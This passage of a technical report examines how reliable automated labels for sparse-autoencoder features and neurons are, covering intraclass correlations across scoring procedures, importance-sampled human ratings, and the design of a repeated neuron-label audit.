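- the random draw of excerpts (five draws)
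- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

Each comparison covered about 100 to 270 features and used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly are the ones that express the labeled concept.

The main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient:

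ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score moves when the procedure changes. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that every feature keeps its score. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score on one run is almost useless for predicting its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Van der Ben and colleagues generally treat an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.50 as poor.

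| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference to either score, but drawing new excerpts made both very unreliable. Purity was just as sensitive to which excerpts were drawn. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.27.

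The low figures for the corpus are the easiest to explain, because a feature may behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the two sources of general web text.

Each draw took ten excerpts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly, and produced a new label and new scores. For one Pythia feature, all five labels were nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore attribute the range to the texts used for scoring.

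The same feature had a detection score of 0.65 on every draw. Detection, by contrast, has low coefficients because the features' scores hardly differ. Their standard deviation on a draw was only about 0.05, which is how much one changed answer moves a score when there are ten activating and ten other passages. A feature that scores 0.65 on detection will therefore probably score about the same on another draw, but this is weak evidence that its label is better than that of a feature scoring 0.60.

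These problems also affect lists of the best-labeled features. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw of scoring texts had, on average, less than one feature in common with the top ten on another draw, which is no better than chance. When only the wording changed, about seven of the ten stayed the same. A feature usually reaches the top ten partly because the scoring texts happen to favor it, and a new draw is unlikely to favor the same features.

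Part of the instability affected all the features at once. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, although Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions. If random variation were independent for each of the 239 features, it would move the average by only about 0.02. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, with similar averages. Something shared by every feature in a draw probably caused this, but the paper doesn't identify it.

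A shared shift lowers the ICC without changing which features rank highest. A rough calculation from the published averages, standard deviations and coefficients suggests that the rankings would be close to random even without the shift, with a correlation between scores on two draws of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. At 0.12, a feature that beats the average by 0.50 on one draw should beat it by only 0.06 on the next.

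OpenAI's scores may be steadier than this because they are correlations over hundreds of token activations, while the simulation prompt that van der Ben and colleagues published calls for one number per text. A correlation of 0.20 based on ten texts has a 95 percent interval from about −0.49 to 0.74, which includes all five of the algebra feature's scores. The study also used a single layer of each model and one scoring model. Still, it would be useful to know how many of the audit's 300 labels would score at least 0.8 again on a second set of excerpts.

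Van der Ben and colleagues were mainly interested in comparing types of sparse autoencoder, but the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than autoencoder type did. They recommend that papers report the corpus, the number of excerpts and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer's version, and at least one measure of stability. The audit reports its explainer and the number of test phrases, but doesn't name the corpus or include a repeat run.

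### Cheaper human ratings

People could replace the model as judge, but having them rate every input is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, put the cost of evaluating a single label on an image model at about $600, with three people rating every image in the dataset. A small random sample would be cheap, but for a rare concept it would often contain no image that fits the label.

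They solve this with importance sampling, which favors informative images and then corrects for that bias. An image is more likely to be chosen if it strongly activates the neuron and if SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, predicts that it fits the label. Every image has some chance of selection. An image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling gets 1/50 of the weight in the final calculation, so the result estimates the correlation over the whole dataset.

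Top-and-random sampling also favors strong activations but has no such correction, so it estimates a different quantity. The effect appeared when Oikarinen and colleagues compared scoring methods on neurons of known function in GPT-2 XL, the model that the audit studied. Correlation over ordinary samples scored 0.999 and F1 scored 0.988, but correlation with top-and-random sampling scored only 0.770.

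The early version of *Beyond Top Activations* reported that importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer images for the same accuracy. The version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026 lowers this figure to about 13. It also reports needing three times fewer ratings per image, for a total cost reduction of about 40 times.

The second saving comes from handling raters' mistakes better. In a trial with five neurons, paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13 percent of the time. That is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1 percent of images show a lizard and two raters both say that an image does, the probability that they are right is

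0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

The study uses the probability that this image shows a lizard, rather than a majority vote, which would count it as one. To calculate that probability, it starts from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead of a fixed 1 percent. Testing a label with 90 images and two raters per image cost 72 cents, and the trial suggested a typical error of 12 to 16 percent of the true correlation.

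Starting from SigLIP's estimates makes the result depend partly on that model's judgments. For one of the two image models, the best labeling method scored 0.24 with those estimates and 0.15 with the fixed 1 percent, though it ranked first both times. The 13 percent error rate was measured on clear concepts such as lizards, and raters would probably disagree more about "words related to comparison". The study tested the weighting only on image models, though it would work equally well for text.

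### Repeating the audit with newer labels

A limited search in October 2026 found no repeat of the Stanford audit with labels written by models from 2025 or 2026. The adaptation by Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva comes close, but it studied other models and didn't measure precision or recall.

A repeat would need to retest the old labels alongside the new ones. If a 2026 model wrote both the labels and the test sentences, a rise in precision from 0.64 to 0.75 could come from better labels or from easier sentences. Testing both sets of labels on sentences from both writers would separate the two effects. If the change in precision typically varied by 0.3 from neuron to neuron, 300 neurons would give a margin of error of about 0.03 on the average improvement. For one neuron with 20 sentences per label, the margin would be about 0.30, too wide to tell whether its new label was better.
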